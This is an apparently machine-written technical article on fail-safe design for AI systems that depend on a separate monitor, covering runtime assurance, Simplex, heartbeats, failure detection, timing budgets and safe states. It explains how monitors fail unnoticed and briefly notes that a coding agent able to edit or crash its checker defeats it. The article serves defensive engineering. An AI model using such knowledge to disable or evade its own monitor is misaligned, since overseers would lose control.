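# Fail-safe design for AI systems that depend on a separate monitor

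## What a separate monitor does and how an AI system comes to depend on it

A system is fail-safe when its failures lead to a safe state, meaning one in which the risk is acceptably low and stays so without the parts that have failed. In an elevator brake, for example, a spring clamps the brake shut and electric power holds it open, so a power cut stops the car. Fail-safe design gets harder when a second unit supervises an AI system. Software that doses insulin sends its commands to a pump with its own limits, a driverless car keeps a link open to a remote centre, and a coding agent submits its commands to a permission checker. The safety of each system depends partly on the second unit, so the designers must decide what happens when that unit is unavailable, responds late or makes an error.

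An AI system that depends on a separate monitor has four parts. The primary controller is the AI component that does the task, and nobody can fully verify its behaviour in advance. The monitor is a separate unit that watches the primary controller or its effects and can permit, change or stop its actions. The fallback controller is simpler and better verified, and it takes over when the monitor rejects the primary controller or when the monitor fails. The actuator is whatever acts on the world, such as a brake, a pump motor or the operating system that runs a command. Runtime assurance means using a monitor and a fallback to keep a system safe in operation instead of proving the primary controller safe beforehand.

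### One decision, from camera to brake

In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) of Collins Aerospace, an aircraft-systems company, described an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network uses each camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and the steering follows that estimate. Three monitors estimate the same distance by older means. One integrates the GPS velocity signal, another finds the line with conventional edge detection, and the third integrates accelerations measured by the inertial sensors. A selector continually picks the estimate with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager turns that estimate into one of three commands: normal, slow or halt.

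Suppose a shadow makes the network estimate that the aircraft is half a metre to the right of the line when it is really four metres to the left. The steering then turns the aircraft further left. The shadow does not affect the GPS monitor, which estimates that the aircraft is four metres from the line and moving farther away. The contingency manager predicts where the aircraft would stop if it braked now. If there is room to spare, it issues the slow command, which shortens the stopping distance and gives the network more images from which to recover a good estimate. If there is not, it issues the halt command, and the brakes act regardless of the network's output. The network is the primary controller, the braking routine is the fallback, and the steering and brakes are the actuators.

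Cofer's team deliberately provoked such errors. They trained one network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., then trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Both times the monitor intervened and the aircraft stayed safe. These two tests show that the mechanism works, but not how often it would miss a real failure.

The primary controller can be a person instead of software. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level, and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes this incident and defines the mechanism behind the recovery as a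 function. The function takes the state of the system, x, and the input that the primary controller proposes, u_des, and returns the input sent to the actuators, u_act. It is designed first to keep the state within the safety constraints, and then to keep u_act as close to u_des as those constraints allow. The definition doesn't depend on where u_des comes from, so it applies equally to an unconscious pilot and a badly trained network.

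Cofer lists four things a monitor can check: the inputs to the learned component, to see whether they resemble its training data; its internal activations; its outputs; and the state of the whole system, such as an aircraft's position on the runway. Checking the state of the whole system is the most direct, since that is where the harm would show.

### Why a small checker helps

Developers following DO-178C, aviation's software standard, have to show that a program does what its requirements specify and nothing else. A reviewer can trace each piece of ordinary code back to a requirement, but Cofer points out that nothing in the code of a learned component traces back to design intent in this way. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) attributes the problem to the specification. For a learned component, the specification is a set of training examples,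 which is always incomplete because no set covers every possible input. Formal methods, which prove mathematically that software meets a specification, can handle some narrow properties of neural networks but do not scale to large ones, so developers are left with testing.

Testing is a poor way to measure the risk of rare disasters. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they kill less often than human drivers, who cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. Cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a chance of about e^(−2.75), or 6 percent, of driving that far without a death. A large fleet can cover the distance, but any change to the code invalidates the record, and developers of learned software change their code all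 the time.

Proof, by contrast, is convincing but takes an enormous amount of work. Jackson and colleagues give the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines. Its proof runs to about 200,000 lines, written by hand over 25 to 30 person-years, or 330 to 400 lines of kernel code per person per year. At that rate, one person would need about three years to verify a checker of 1,000 lines and roughly 3,000 years to verify a driving system of a million lines. The extrapolation is crude, since effort need not grow in proportion to length, but it explains why designers want a small trusted base. This is the part of the system on which safety depends, kept small enough to verify, so that everything outside it can fail without making the system unsafe.

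A checker can be much smaller than the system it checks, often because checking an answer is easier than finding one. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates this with sorting. An engineer has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that has been proved correct. The fast program may rearrange the list only through a small verified routine that cannot add, delete or alter items. When it finishes, a checker runs through the list once to confirm that the items are in order. If the check fails, or a timer expires first, bubble sort sorts the list instead. For 1,000 items, the check needs 999 comparisons, while bubble sort may need 499,500. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that a human being could take the fast program's place.

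Physical systems seldom allow such a clear test. There may be no way to tell whether a steering command is the right one. Sha argues that the monitor only needs to check whether the command would keep the system within the margin from which the simple controller can keep it stable. The monitor rejects any command that might take the system outside that margin and allows all others, including foolish ones. It can be simple in large part because it checks this weaker condition instead of correctness.

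Hobbs and colleagues observe that verifying the safety mechanism gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat this verification when someone updates the primary controller. They also warn that a monitor adds components that can fail and gives an attacker more to attack, and they advise against using one where a simple controller would do the job or where the primary controller can be exhaustively verified. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) concede in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that a small checker is not always possible, because a guard that has to perceive its surroundings may itself need AI.

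### Simplex and its relatives

The best-known form of this pattern, Simplex, dates from well before people worried about neural networks in cars. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes this architecture, which was developed at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Simplex was a response to factory managers' fear of upgrading their systems. At one plant described in the paper, the research department had found a better process and shown that it worked on a pilot line, but managers never installed it because the last change to the control code had stopped production.

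The standard protection at the time was to run copies of the software on several computers and act on the majority's output. Sha and colleagues saw a paradox in this, because if one of three computers is upgraded, the other two outvote it however good the upgrade is, and if two are upgraded, any bug they share wins the vote. Simplex instead let a new program control the equipment for as long as the equipment stayed within its safety limits. If the equipment was not inherently fail-safe, a trusted safety unit stood between the new program and the rest of the system. The team demonstrated Simplex on an inverted pendulum, which topples unless a controller keeps correcting it. They invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bug they liked at the application level. The team reported that these changes could improve control but not make it worse.

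Sha restated the idea in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral thesis written under Sha, interpreted it more broadly, as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha's favourite example was the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is elaborate and new to that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which have been in service for more than 25 years. While the normal controller is flying the aircraft, it should stay within the envelope that the secondary controller can handle.

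In the original Simplex, engineers have to trust both the fallback controller and the module that decides when to switch. Mehmood (2021) describes a later "black-box" version that checks the fallback's planned commands while the system runs, which guarantees safety even if the fallback is unverified.

Engineers have reinvented the arrangement many times, and the vocabulary is a mess.

| Name of the pattern | Does the task | Checks | Takes over |
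|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Advanced or high-performance controller | Decision module | Baseline or high-assurance controller |
| Runtime assurance | Primary, nominal or complex controller | Monitor | Backup, recovery or reversionary controller |
| Doer/checker, commander/monitor | Doer, commander | Checker, monitor | Often nothing: the checker shuts off the output |
| Safety bag | Main computer | Safety bag | Safety bag or main computer restores a safe state |

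The term "baseline controller" can be confusing because Mehmood uses it for the fallback, while Hobbs and colleagues found it used in the literature for the primary controller. They also distinguish recovery controllers from reversionary controllers, a difference that the names tend to obscure. A recovery controller handles an emergency and returns control as soon as it can, as in the F-16, while a reversionary controller finishes the rest of the task itself, though less skillfully.

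### Loggers and spare copies

Of these monitors, the "safety bag" has the clearest definition. IEC (2000), the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard on functional safety, describes it as an external monitor on an independent computer, built to a different specification, whose only function is to ensure that the main computer performs "safe, not necessarily correct, actions". Two similar arrangements do not meet this definition.

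A logger records what the primary controller does but has no power over it, so a logger alone cannot prevent an accident. Its records may help investigators afterward. Someone reading them live might also press a stop button, in which case the person and the button together make up the monitor.

A system with a redundant copy of its primary controller can stop when the two copies' outputs differ. This guards well against a broken chip, but not against a design mistake, because both copies contain it. For example, two networks with the same morning-only training would both steer off the same taxiway in the same afternoon light, and their outputs would match. The monitor therefore needs a different specification from the controller's, so that it can detect design mistakes that a copy would repeat.

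The monitor also has to keep working during the failure it guards against. Sha asks engineers to verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs on time and works correctly under every fault they have assumed. A checker that shares memory with a coding agent fails the first requirement if the agent can edit the checker.

### The removal test

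The effect of losing a monitor depends partly on where it sits. In Simplex, a safety unit carries all communication between the application programs and the rest of the system. This lets it lock a faulty program in a safe condition, but it also means that communication stops if the unit fails, which an operator would notice. If a monitor sits outside the communication path and intervenes only occasionally, its failure leaves the primary controller running unguarded. An operator would not notice this failure, even though the system depends on its monitor too.

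Under a removal test, an AI system depends on its monitor if taking the monitor away, and changing nothing else, would make the system stop, become unsafe, or become unlawful to run. A monitor can be useful even if the system does not depend on it. The test gives four kinds of dependence rather than three, because a system can stop for two different reasons.

An AI system can depend on a separate monitor in two ways. Under *permission* dependence, the designers have made the system block every action that lacks a live signal from the monitor. Under *operation* dependence, the system needs answers that it cannot produce by itself. A dummy monitor that replies "approved" to every message can be used to tell the two apart. It would set a permission-dependent system running again, which is dangerous, but it would not help a car that needs to know which side of a fallen tree to pass.

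*Assurance* dependence means that the safety argument relies on the monitor. It is the hardest kind to see, because a system can be unsafe even when nothing goes wrong. If the monitors were removed from the taxiing aircraft on a day when the light suits the network, it would taxi as well as before, but engineers would have lost their reason for believing that it will stay on the tarmac. Watching the system will not reveal this dependence, so an engineer has to read the safety case, the documented argument that the system is acceptably safe, and strike out every step that relies on the monitor.

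*Law* dependence exists when an approval, licence or permit names the monitor or a type of monitor. Running the system without the required monitor is then a breach, even if the system is safe.

### Four systems under the test

Suppose dosing software calculates insulin doses from glucose readings and sends each dose to a pump, which rejects any dose above a limit. The pump's limit check is the monitor. Sha describes a similar case, a pump that lets a patient press a button for morphine after surgery. The patient is a component that nobody can verify, yet the system must still be certifiably safe. If the insulin pump's limit check is removed and the pump accepts no unchecked dose, automated dosing stops, which is permission dependence. The argument that the system will not give an overdose also loses its main support, which is assurance dependence. If the software is approved only for use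 with a pump that has such a check, there is law dependence too. There is no operation dependence, because the software can calculate the next dose without the check. It does need the glucose sensor, but the sensor is not a monitor because it supplies data and does not veto doses. It is a companion unit, a separately made device that the product needs.

A driverless car with remote helpers has a different pattern of dependence. Suppose the car drives without live approval and sends a question to a human helper only when its software cannot resolve a scene. If the helpers become unavailable, the car drives normally until the first such scene and then waits, which is operation dependence. Whether there is also assurance dependence depends on the wording of the safety case. The safety case does not rely on the helpers if the car avoids collisions entirely by its own means, but it relies on them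 considerably if a helper must confirm that nobody is under the car before it moves off after a crash. A permit that requires a working link would add law dependence.

A drone's dependence on its ground station changes during the flight. Before take-off, the drone can keep its motors off until it receives a signal from the ground station, which is permission dependence. In the air, cutting the motors when the signal is lost would make the drone crash, so designers let it fly home or land by itself instead. Its remaining dependence is mostly assurance dependence, because someone on the ground was keeping it clear of other aircraft, and also law dependence where the operating approval requires a ground station. Any system that cannot safely stop where it is needs the test applied separately to each phase of its work.

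The test is easiest to misread for a coding agent, which proposes commands that a checker allows or refuses. If the system is fail-closed, meaning that it blocks the action when no answer comes, the agent halts when the checker fails, and everyone notices. If it is fail-open, the commands go through and the agent finishes its work, perhaps faster than usual, so it looks independent of the checker. But if the company gave the agent access to live customer data only because a checker was in place, the assurance dependence is as strong as it can be, and nothing on the screen shows that the checker has failed. The checker may also be weak even when it is running. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that for general-purpose agents it is hard to specify what a correct action is, let alone check for it.

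A system that depends on its monitor in several ways needs a separate repair for each. If the insulin pump's maker goes out of business and another maker's pump replaces theirs, permission signals can resume as soon as the two devices exchange messages. The safety argument is valid again only after someone has shown that the new pump catches the same errors in time. The law may also require a regulator's agreement, and until the regulator agrees, the system has to stay switched off, even if it works and may well be safe.

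## How a monitor fails and how the system notices

A failed monitor can be repaired only after a person or a circuit notices the failure, and some failures are much easier to notice than others. If the limit check in an insulin pump crashes, the dosing software receives no reply. If the check runs normally but someone has set the limit too high, the software receives approval for an overdose, and that approval looks like any other.

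The table lists seven ways a monitor can fail. Detecting a failure "from outside" means detecting it using only the monitor's messages and their timing.

| Failure | What the supervised system receives | Can it detect the failure from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Nothing | Yes, after a timeout |
| Lost link | Nothing | Yes, after a timeout, but it looks the same as a crash |
| Late answer | A correct answer that comes too late to use | Yes, if every answer has a deadline |
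| Overload | Slow answers, or answers to only some requests | Yes, if the system times and counts the answers |
| Stale data | Prompt answers about an old situation | Only if each answer carries the time of the measurement behind it |
| False alarm | A veto | It receives the veto but cannot tell that the veto was needless |
| Missed danger | An approval, or no veto | No |

A missed danger is the worst case because the monitor appears to be working normally. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested a monitor on a neural network that detects pedestrians in simulated driving. Their rule required the network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of frames. In 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed 31 times without signalling an error. The monitor caught 29 of these failures. In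 the other two, the network confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered that mistake. Checking the monitor's timing would not have revealed the gap, because the monitor was still running.

### Heartbeats and timeouts

A heartbeat is a regular signal whose absence shows that a unit or link has failed. Chandra, Thareja and George (2026), in *AVD*, specify one for a wheelchair that a remote operator drives over the internet. A small computer on the chair receives the operator's commands and passes them to a microcontroller, which drives the motors and acts as the monitor. The heartbeat works as follows:

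1. Every 100 ms the computer sends a message containing a sequence number, the time of sending, the commanded speed and a checksum.
2. The microcontroller discards any message whose sequence number is not higher than the last, so an old command cannot pass as a new one.
3. If 500 ms go by without a valid message, which amounts to five missed heartbeats, the microcontroller commands zero speed and signals a fault.
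4. After another 1,000 ms without a valid message, it applies the brake.
5. The chair stays still until a new session begins and the operator releases and presses a dead-man control again.

The last step prevents an intermittent link from starting and stopping the chair by itself. The team has specified this sequence but has not yet tested it by injecting faults.

In the wheelchair, the monitor checks for a heartbeat from the unit it supervises. To notice the loss of its monitor, a system also needs a heartbeat from the monitor, and the timer for that heartbeat should run on the computer that has to act if it stops. *Maxwait* (2026) gives the example of a cockpit computer that sends regular empty messages to a door computer. The door computer's own timer detects their absence within a bounded time, even if the whole network fails.

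Silence does not prove that the sender has crashed. *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) explains that when message delays have no upper limit, a failure detector may wrongly suspect a healthy unit. Delays on the public internet have no upper limit, whereas those on a short cable inside the wheelchair are predictable. Designers therefore wait for several misses before they declare a loss. Suppose a radio link loses 1 percent of heartbeats at random. The chance of losing three in a row is one in a million, but a system that sends ten heartbeats a second sends 864,000 a day, so if it stopped after three misses, it would stop needlessly about once a day. Waiting for five misses would reduce that to about once in 30 years but add 200 ms of delay. Real losses come in bursts, for example when a vehicle enters a tunnel, so needless stops would be more frequent than these figures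 suggest.

Other detectors adjust the timeout to the link. *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?* (2026), a benchmark of failure detectors, describes one that uses recent heartbeats to estimate when the next will arrive, then adds a fixed margin. An "accrual" detector gives a level of suspicion instead of a yes or no. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) defines this level as φ = −log₁₀ P, where P is the probability of receiving a heartbeat from the machine. At φ = 1 that probability is 10 percent, and at φ = 3 it is 0.1 percent. A vehicle could slow down at φ = 1 and stop at φ = 3. The safety drawback of both methods is that the timeout grows as the link gets worse, so a designer who needs a guaranteed reaction time has to cap it.

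### What a heartbeat leaves out

A heartbeat shows only that the code sending it is running. If a separate routine sends the heartbeats, they can continue while the checking routine is stuck. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, a book chapter on the reliability of safety software, gives livelock as an example of a failure that may go undetected without fairly subtle instrumentation. In a livelock, a program cycles through the same states forever without finishing its task.

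One remedy is to send the heartbeat only after a completed check. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a system that stops an industrial robot when a camera detects a person too close to it. Two identical computers each process the images and monitor each other. In each cycle, a computer discards outdated frames and analyses the newest one. It sends a heartbeat only if the analysis finished on time and its supply voltage is stable. Otherwise, it orders an emergency stop.

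Each computer also has a watchdog timer, a hardware counter that runs down to zero unless it is restarted. Working software restarts it in time. If the software hangs, the counter reaches zero and the timer puts the system into a safe state or restarts the processor. The timer needs no information about what the software does.

When Huang's team injected faults, the system detected a lost heartbeat in 52 ms (the threshold was 50 ms) and a drop in supply voltage in 38 ms. It took 2,010 ms to detect a sensor fault, because the team had set that threshold at two seconds to avoid false triggers. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 metres in that time, so the design depends on the second computer to keep protecting people in the meantime.

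Self-tests can find some errors unrelated to timing. The dosing software might send the pump a dose it should reject, while a separate switch keeps the motor off, and check that the pump rejects it. A test dose just above the correct limit catches more errors than a much larger one. If someone has set the limit at 60 units instead of 6, a test dose of 7 units will reveal the mistake, but a dose of 500 will miss it. Tests also need to run often enough for the device. A test that runs once a minute can leave a fault undetected for a minute, which is short for an insulin pump but far too long for a car's brakes. Texas Instruments, a chip maker, calls the longest time that a safety mechanism takes to detect a fault the "fault diagnostic test time interval".

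### A timing budget

Suppose a car's monitor sends a heartbeat every 100 ms, the car declares the monitor lost after three missed heartbeats, and it needs another 200 ms to apply the brakes. In the worst case, the monitor fails just after it sends a heartbeat. The three misses then occur at 100, 200 and 300 ms, and the brakes act at 500 ms. At 15 m/s, or 54 km/h, the car travels 7.5 metres in that half second.

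The car is still moving at full speed when the brakes come on. If it slows at 6 m/s², it needs another 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres to stop, for a total of 26.25 metres. Sending heartbeats twice as often would save 150 ms, or 2.25 metres. The wheelchair's settings would be much too slow here, since a car would travel 22.5 metres in the 1.5 seconds before the brake engages. The wheelchair moves at less than 2 km/h and would cover at most 0.83 metres in the same time.

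In ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, the limit for such a budget is the *fault-tolerant time interval*, the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) states that the time to detect the fault plus the time to reach a safe state must be less than this interval. In an automated car, the reaction to a fault may include switching to a fallback controller, and *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) requires every step of that switch to fit inside the interval.

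A car's practical deadline is the last moment when braking can still prevent a collision. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres per second and an obstacle is 30 metres ahead when the primary controller fails to detect it and the monitor fails too. The car needs 18.75 metres to stop, so it must begin braking within (30 − 18.75) / 15 = 0.75 seconds. The half-second budget leaves a margin of a quarter of a second.

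That margin depends on two uncertain numbers, one of which is the time when the hazard begins. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the industry can record definitively when a fault occurs but relies on subjective judgement for when the hazard begins. The paper proposes a hazard score from 0 to 100, calculated from factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility. Engineers would measure how long the score takes to cross a threshold after a fault, and use the shortest time they find.

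The other is the system's own speed. In one of Huang's scenarios, the path from camera to decision took 35 ms on average but 58 ms in the slowest of 10,000 cycles. A safety budget has to use the slowest time, and a longer test could turn up a slower one, since 10,000 cycles at 35 ms each last only about six minutes.

### Who monitors the monitor?

If the wheelchair's microcontroller crashes, it can't apply the brake, so Chandra and colleagues require an external watchdog and a motor-enable line that is off by default. If every monitor needed its own monitor, the chain would never end, so designers make each layer much simpler than the one it watches. For example, a thousand-line program may check a neural network, a timer that only counts may watch that program, and the timer may control a relay, a switch that an electric current holds in position.

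The relay usually works on the *de-energise-to-trip* principle, like the elevator brake that needs power to stay open. The monitor continuously supplies current to a coil, which holds closed the contact through which the motor gets its power. If the monitor loses power, its output drops or a wire breaks, the current stops, a spring opens the contact, and the motor loses power. With the opposite arrangement, energise-to-trip, the monitor has to send current to stop the motor, so a broken wire has no visible effect until someone needs to stop the motor.

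De-energising does not protect against a microcontroller that freezes with its output stuck on, which Chandra's team lists as an open gap in the wheelchair. Engineers can close such a gap by requiring a signal that keeps alternating between on and off. A capacitor passes a changing voltage but blocks a steady one, so a relay fed through a suitable capacitor circuit opens when the output freezes, whether on or off. The checking software has to generate the alternation itself, because a hardware pulse generator might keep running after the software hangs.

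The relay can also fail if its contact welds shut or its spring breaks, so designers can put two contacts in series and test each one separately. The chain of monitors thus ends with parts that fail in a few well-known ways, at rates engineers can measure. Huang's two computers also supervise each other, which works as long as only one fails at a time, but a shared software fault could defeat both.

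### Fail-closed or fail-open

Once the system notices that the monitor is gone, it either fails closed, blocking the primary controller's actions, or fails open, letting them through. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, give the example of railway signalling, which fails closed by setting signals to "stop" when it detects any of several failures. They argue that when a dependable conventional safety layer stands behind an AI system, the AI's mistakes affect reliability rather than safety, because they cause needless stops rather than accidents. Failing closed also means that the primary controller gains no freedom by crashing the monitor, whether accidentally or deliberately.

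The case for failing open is strongest where stopping is dangerous. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI-controlled robots, gives the examples of robots that are balancing, carrying a load or in contact with something. Suppose the primary controller makes one dangerous error per 10,000 hours and the monitor takes 40 seconds to restart, roughly what Huang's computers needed after a severe fault. The chance of a dangerous error during the restart is 40 / 3,600 / 10,000, or about one in 900,000. If more than one in 900,000 abrupt stops causes an equally bad accident, it is safer to keep going.

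This calculation assumes that the gap is short and that whatever disabled the monitor did not also disturb the primary controller. If nobody notices the loss for a month, the chance of a dangerous error rises to about 7 percent. A fail-open system therefore needs a loud alarm and a time limit. Pilz, which makes industrial safety controls, proposes running for a limited time after a fault to complement the usual practice of cutting the energy, and notes that no standard describes this approach yet.

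Designers can make different choices for different parts of the machine. The survey recommends that when a link is lost or an authorisation is out of date, the machine should lose the abilities that depend on it but continue to control balance, load support and braking locally. In the wheelchair design, losing the front camera or the laser scanner stops remote driving, but the occupant can still use the joystick. Losing an auxiliary camera only raises an alert and lowers the speed. For a software agent, the choice depends on which commands its permission checker guards.

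### Failures that stay hidden until a test

If a monitor that rarely has to act fails unnoticed, the half-second budget never applies. Engineers measure this risk with the average probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFDavg), the average probability that a safety function is out of action when needed. The IEC standard uses this measure for functions needed no more than once a year.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides, derive the usual formula. Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until a test, and let T be the time between tests. The probability that the monitor has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. This probability rises from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, so its average is

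PFDavg ≈ λT/2.

For λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and a test every year (8,760 hours), PFDavg is about 4.4 × 10⁻³, so the monitor would be out of action for about one danger in 230. With a test every month (730 hours), PFDavg falls to about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴, or one danger in 2,700. In a fleet of 1,000 such monitors, about nine fail in a year. With yearly tests, those nine have been out of action for an average of about six months when the test finds them.

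Heartbeats reduce λ, the rate of hidden dangerous failures, because the system detects a crash within 300 ms. If they reveal nine out of ten dangerous failures, the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) falls tenfold without any extra tests. This holds only if the system stays in a safe state during the repair. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of an undersea valve with a failure rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. If production continues during a one-month repair, the known outage alone adds 5.8 × 10⁻³ to PFDavg. A fail-open system also raises its PFDavg whenever it runs without its monitor.

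The formula assumes that the monitor's failure rate is constant, meaning the monitor does not wear out, and that λT is much less than one. It assumes that tests and repairs take negligible time, that each test finds every dangerous failure, and that the monitor is as good as new afterwards. It also assumes that dangers are rare. If the monitor has to prevent an accident every day, a hidden failure will almost always lead to an accident before the next monthly test, so testing does little to help.

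Assuming that tests are perfect can make a monitor seem much more reliable than it is. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) calls a test partial if it detects only some failures. Suppose a monthly test finds 90 percent of dangerous failures, and only a full inspection every ten years finds the rest. The failures found monthly contribute about 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ to the probability of failure, and the rest contribute about 4.4 × 10⁻³. The total is 4.7 × 10⁻³, which is slightly worse than the probability with one perfect test a year.

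The formula does not apply to a learned monitor's errors. ISO 26262 distinguishes random hardware failures, such as a cracked solder joint, from systematic failures, which come from the design. A monitor that mistakes a certain kind of pedestrian for a statue has had that fault since it was installed, so it did not develop the fault at some rate λ, and a routine test does not remove it. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* models such a software error as a constant probability of failure per demand and argues that it contributes nothing to PFDavg.

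Yang and Wang's monitor, which used written rules instead of a learned model, missed two of 31 failures, or 6.5 percent. With so few cases, the true rate for such scenarios could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 21 percent. If that monitor ran on the hardware in the example above, monthly instead of yearly testing would reduce its total chance of missing a danger from about 6.9 percent to 6.5 percent. According to *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a safety glossary from the chip maker Microchip, only a change to the design, process or function can eliminate a systematic failure.

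## What counts as a safe state

A fail-closed system blocks its primary controller, which can leave a car in a traffic lane, a patient without insulin or a robot on one leg. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines a safe state as one "in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk". By that definition, a car with no faults on an ordinary trip is in a safe state. After a failure, the state is safe only if the risk stays acceptably low without the failed parts.

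Five tests make the definition usable:

1. **Reach.** Can the system get there in the time it has, from wherever it is when the failure occurs?
2. **Stability.** Will it stay there until help arrives?
3. **Independence.** Can it reach and hold the state without the failed parts, including anything that failed along with them?
4. **Bystanders.** Is the state safe for people nearby as well as for users?
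5. **Exit.** Can the system leave the state without creating a new danger?

### Fail-safe, fail-silent and fail-operational

Stolte and colleagues classify a system's response to a particular combination of faults. One of their examples is a car whose steering has two electric motors and no mechanical link to the wheel. Suppose the steering needs 10 newton-metres of torque and one motor switches itself off after a fault.

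- The faulty motor is *fail-safe*, because it stops doing its job and stays in a defined, harmless condition.
- If the other motor can supply all 10 newton-metres, the steering as a whole is *fail-operational*, because it works as well as before.
- If the other motor can supply only 6, and the car can still drive safely at a lower speed, the steering is *fail-degraded*.
- If 6 newton-metres is too little to steer safely, the steering is *fail-unsafe*, even though the faulty motor behaved exactly as its designers intended.

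A claim that a system is fail-safe is incomplete unless it names the faults it covers and the level of the system it applies to. Many engineers use "fail-operational" more loosely, for any system that keeps working after a failure, perhaps with less ability. This sense is more useful for systems with a fallback controller, because the fallback is usually less capable than the controller it replaces. Graceful degradation means losing ability in planned steps, as when Cofer's taxiing aircraft slows down before it stops.

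A *fail-silent* component stops producing output when it fails. This keeps it from sending wrong commands, but whether the silence is safe depends on the rest of the system. When a coding agent's permission checker crashes, for example, the agent may block actions (fail closed) or allow them (fail open). Stolte and colleagues leave the term out of their taxonomy, partly because silence from a unit that normally transmits all the time is itself a signal, which is the principle behind a heartbeat.

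### Trains, aircraft and drones

A train can reach a safe state by braking, but only if the track ahead is clear for its full stopping distance. A train travelling at 160 km/h and slowing at 0.8 m/s² needs 56 seconds and 1.2 kilometres to stop.

A system that has stopped can still become dangerous. In July 2013, an oil train was parked on a slope in Quebec when its lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters put out the fire and shut down the engine, which had been supplying air to the brakes. The air leaked away, and the crew had set too few handbrakes to hold the train. It rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where 47 people died. The stop failed the stability and independence tests, even though the train stayed still for about an hour after the engine was shut down. Stopping can also be the wrong response. If a passenger train catches fire in a tunnel, it is often better to drive it out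 than to stop it in the smoke.

An aircraft has no equivalent of the brake. Its nearest safe state is on the ground, possibly hours away, and something has to keep flying it until it lands. Its flight controls therefore have to be fail-operational, which is why the Boeing 777 has a secondary controller.

A small drone that loses its control link has more choices. It can loiter, fly home, land where it is, or cut its motors and perhaps deploy a parachute. None of these options passes all five tests everywhere.

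Loitering gives the link time to recover but drains the battery. If the drone has 12 minutes of power left, needs 5 to get home and must keep 2 in reserve, it can loiter for at most 5 minutes. Returning home requires navigation and a clear route, so it fails the independence test if the interference that broke the link also blocks satellite positioning. Landing requires less power, but there may be a road or a crowd below. Cutting the motors takes effect almost immediately and depends on little equipment, but is usually the most dangerous option for people underneath. It can still be right if the drone is over an empty field and drifting towards an airport.

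The best choice changes along the route, so the operator should plan it for each stretch before take-off. The plan should also cover what the drone does when the link returns. If it is halfway home, it should discard any commands queued during the outage and wait for the operator to take control deliberately, much as the remotely driven wheelchair waits for a new session.

### Robots that fall when the power goes

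Machinery standards assume that a machine is safe once its power is cut, but a walking humanoid robot falls over without power. Its safe state is standing still, which requires working motors, sensors and balancing software. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch the "fail-passive gap".

A team from Siemens put a Unitree G1 humanoid in a work cell of 3 by 1.5 metres and guarded the open side with a light curtain, a set of beams that detects anyone who steps through. When someone breaks a beam, a safety controller outside the robot sends it a wireless stop command. If the link fails, a timer on the robot expires and the robot stops by itself. The team broke the link in four ways, three times each, and the robot always came to a balanced standstill, taking between 0.5 and 1.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s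 covers 2.1 metres in 1.3 seconds, so the curtain has to be at least that far from the robot's reach, and farther if the robot may be walking towards it.

Twelve successes are encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 22 percent. Two monitored power switches in a comparable Siemens design for ordinary machines have a calculated rate of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 690 million hours. Nobody has established such a figure for the robot's balancing software. Standing still therefore passes the independence test if the link fails, but not if the balancing computer fails.

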